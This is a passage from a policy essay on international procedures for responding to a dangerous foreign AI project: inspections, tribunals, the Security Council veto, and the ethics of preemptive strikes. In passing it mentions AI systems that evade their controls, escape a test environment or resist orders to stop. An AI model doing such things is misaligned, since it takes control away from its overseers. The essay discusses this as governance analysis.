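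But the companies set the terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions, and they add that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

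The Security Council could hardly authorize force on the basis of a conclusion if it could not see the grounds for it. These arrangements also cover only American companies, so if A were the United States and B were China, they would give the Council no inspector inside the accused company.

### When the catastrophe never happens

In Iraq, the search for the weapons showed that the war's main justification was false. The American Interest judged in 2005 that the failure to find them had all but ruled out another war of that kind. But a destroyed AI system would cause no catastrophe whether it had been harmless or deadly, so A could call every strike a success. Existing law offers little help with dangers that have not yet caused harm. Lubin argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that international law barely regulates the peacetime development of military technology and mostly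 reacts to violations after the damage is done.

Even if reviewers could learn what the system would have done, that might tell them little about A's judgment. Suppose A attacks only projects that it correctly estimates have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. About ninety-nine of every hundred projects it destroyed would have been harmless. Reviewers would need to know hundreds of outcomes to tell whether A's estimates were accurate.

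Reviewers would have to judge instead whether A's fear was reasonable. Courts often make this kind of judgment. When a patient dies, a court decides whether the doctor was negligent by asking what a competent doctor would have done with the same information. Reviewers could similarly ask whether the early version had evaded its controls, whether the company's managers knew, and whether A had reported its own analysts' doubts.

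They could also test a saved copy of the unfinished system in isolation, if one survived. If A had filed a prediction before the attack, such as an 80% chance that the saved version would resist an order to stop, the result would count for or against A. The test would show how well A understood the unfinished system, but not what the finished system would have done.

Judging whether an attack was reasonable is still a weaker check than searching for the weapons. If the United States had bombed Iraq's suspected weapons sites in 2003 and never occupied the country, nobody would have found that the sites were empty. Reviewers would have learned that several countries' intelligence services believed the weapons existed, and they might well have called the bombing reasonable. Investigators looked so hard at the aluminium tubes and at Curveball because nobody had found the weapons.

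This problem would be smaller if A had to pay for the damage from its attack whatever the reviewers concluded, because nobody would need to prove what the system would have done. Many legal systems apply a similar rule to companies that blast rock, which must pay for damage to their neighbours' houses however careful they were. If the reviewers found A's evidence strong, other states could share the cost, since Buchanan and Keohane regard a justified action as a service to everyone. If they found it weak, A would pay alone and owe a penalty as well. The cost would not deter a government that truly expected a catastrophe, because it would be tiny compared with the harm, but it would also not deter a rich government willing to pay to set back its rival.

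### What a veto leaves possible

If B is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto any resolution authorizing force against itself. But no state has a veto in the General Assembly, which created the scientific panel and could commission an inquiry into B's company in the same way. Since April 2022, the Assembly has also had to debate any Security Council veto within ten working days, so B would face public questions about its reasons.

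In its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the UN General Assembly claimed the power to recommend collective measures, including armed force, when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. But these recommendations are not binding, and lawyers disagree about whether they can make an otherwise unlawful attack lawful.

Persuading the UN Security Council's permanent members to give up the veto is not realistic. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane report that thirty-five states backed a request by the UN Secretary-General that permanent members not use the veto to block action against crimes such as genocide. Buchanan and Keohane thought the permanent members were highly unlikely to institutionalize such a promise. They would have even more reason to keep the veto when the accused was one of their own companies.

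The loss of authorized force matters less when the target is a nuclear-armed great power, because the resulting war could easily kill more people than the strike was expected to save. The lack of inspection matters more, and inspection requires B's consent in advance. Daley warns that verification cannot create a common interest in restraint. A country that expects a large lead in AI to give it a lasting advantage has little reason to let foreigners monitor its work.

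### Deciding quickly enough

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, horizons would grow about 1.8-fold during a 90-day inquiry and about tenfold in a year. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, which would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, during a year of deliberation.

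Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports a slower rate from the UN panel's July report, with the complexity of tasks AI can complete doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity would still grow three to eight times in a year. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's worry that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The IAEA's inquiry into Syria's reactor lasted long enough for about twelve doublings at METR's rate.

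These figures describe the field as a whole, and a time horizon measures mainly how well models do software work, not how likely they are to escape. B's system would also stop improving if the company suspended its run while inspectors worked, so only the decision to suspend has to be quick.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can order provisional measures long before its final judgment if a claim is plausible and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, only eighteen days after Ukraine had applied. Russia ignored the order. An AI tribunal could act as quickly, but its orders could be just as ineffective unless B had agreed to obey them and other states were ready to respond if B did not.

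### A ladder that begins with inspection

A workable procedure would need rules that A and B had both accepted before either accused the other. Daley describes some of the machinery. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, a jointly run secretariat would check the records and ask for access when something looked wrong, and the parties would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. The responses could then rise in this order:

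1. Any member may demand an explanation, which the company must give within days.
2. Inspectors stationed at the company investigate and report to all members.
3. If they find the accusation plausible, an independent tribunal may suspend the run for up to 30 days.
4. If the company ignores the tribunal, members stop selling it chips and buying its services.
5. If the inspectors confirm a loss of control and the company still refuses to stop, the Security Council may authorize members to disable the site by the least harmful means.

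An inspection needs a broad trigger, but force needs a very narrow one. In the Hugging Face incident, an AI system escaped from a test environment. If such an escape triggered an inspection, inspectors from several countries would have gone to OpenAI last summer, and a tribunal might have ordered a pause. That seems sensible, since OpenAI's chief executive said the incident had forced the company to pause training anyway. If the same event had triggered force, other countries could have bombed OpenAI. Standing inspectors would make a narrow trigger usable, because they could see whether developers had tried and failed to shut a system down. Companies might hide incidents to avoid inspections, so concealment would have to count as a breach too.

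A deposit from the accuser would discourage false alarms, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a 30-day pause costs B's company $1 billion, and A has to pay that sum if the inspectors find nothing. At the rate METR has measured, AI time horizons grow by about a fifth in 30 days, and A might pay $1 billion to put a rival that far behind. It would be better for A to suspend its own largest training run for the same 30 days, so that the accusation doesn't give it a lead over B. Asking for an explanation should be free, or poorer countries couldn't use the procedure.

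The tribunal would also need judges without a commercial stake in the outcome. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A similar rule for governments would exclude the United States and China, and probably Britain and France, which also have AI industries. Norway might also be excluded, because its state wealth fund owns shares in thousands of companies.

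The bar on people with a stake in the dispute works better for individuals. The World Trade Organization normally keeps citizens of the disputing countries off its panels, and an AI tribunal could also exclude anyone who owned shares in a frontier developer or had recently worked for one. This would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best, but they could still give evidence.

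In Buchanan and Keohane's later paper, a legitimate institution gives people a reason to comply even when they disagree with a decision. B would have such a reason to accept a pause it thought mistaken if it had helped write the rules and A's companies faced the same inspectors. It would have much less reason to obey a tribunal that A and its allies set up after the accusation.

### If the danger is real and no body will act

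Suppose inspectors confirm that the early version evaded its controls. The company ignores the order to pause, B vetoes any action, and the run will finish in three weeks. A's leaders believe that billions of people will die.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues that a state may override even the rights of innocent people in a "supreme emergency," when the danger is both imminent and of an extraordinary and horrifying kind. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had hardly any other way to strike at Germany. He thinks the emergency had passed by 1942, before most of the bombing took place, and that leaders who kill innocent people in an emergency still bear guilt for it.

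The deaths of billions would clearly be horrifying enough for Walzer's exception, and three weeks might count as imminent. But Britain was already fighting a war of self-defence, and the exception concerns how a state may fight when it faces disaster. It does not give one government the authority to judge another's AI project. An attack may also fail, even in an emergency. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the aircraft that claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. If copies of B's system survived elsewhere, A might kill people without removing the danger.

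Kosovo is closer to A's problem, because a group of states acted there when the Security Council would not. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its repression of Kosovo's Albanians. Russia and China would have vetoed a Council authorization. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which Sweden initiated and the South African judge Richard Goldstone co-chaired, called the campaign "illegal but legitimate" in 2000. It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, and legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The commission used "legitimate" to mean something close to morally justified, not that NATO had the right to decide.

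NATO nevertheless had more support than A would have. Its nineteen governments agreed to act, and the Security Council rejected, by twelve votes to three, a Russian draft that demanded an end to the bombing. The world could also see refugees fleeing across the borders, whereas A would have a forecast. A's target might also have nuclear weapons.

The main objection to any such exception is that every attacker will claim it. When Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, it said that Georgia was committing genocide in South Ossetia, but an EU-commissioned inquiry found no basis for the charge. Russia also accused Ukraine of genocide before invading in 2022, and Ukraine challenged that accusation at the International Court of Justice. A government that wanted to destroy a rival's AI project could just as easily announce that disaster was three weeks away. Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency"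 in December 1939 to argue for violating Norway's neutrality, when Britain was in much less danger than it would be a year later.

One answer is to allow no exceptions to the rule but consider the circumstances when judging whoever breaks it. In 1884 an English court tried two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, who had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive. The judges refused to accept necessity as a defence to murder and sentenced both men to death, but the government reduced the sentence to six months in prison. If A's leaders attacked outside the procedure, they would also have broken the law, and they would have to give reviewers their evidence and fully compensate B's people. Leaders who believed they were saving billions of lives should be willing to accept those consequences.

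This would expose some pretexts, but it would not stop a sincere government with bad evidence. No court could force a nuclear power to appear, either. Other governments would have to judge A's claim without learning whether the catastrophe would have happened. They could still check whether A had asked for inspections and stopped its own comparable projects before striking. They should also be sceptical if A had spent years planning the strike, because it could have used those years to negotiate inspections.
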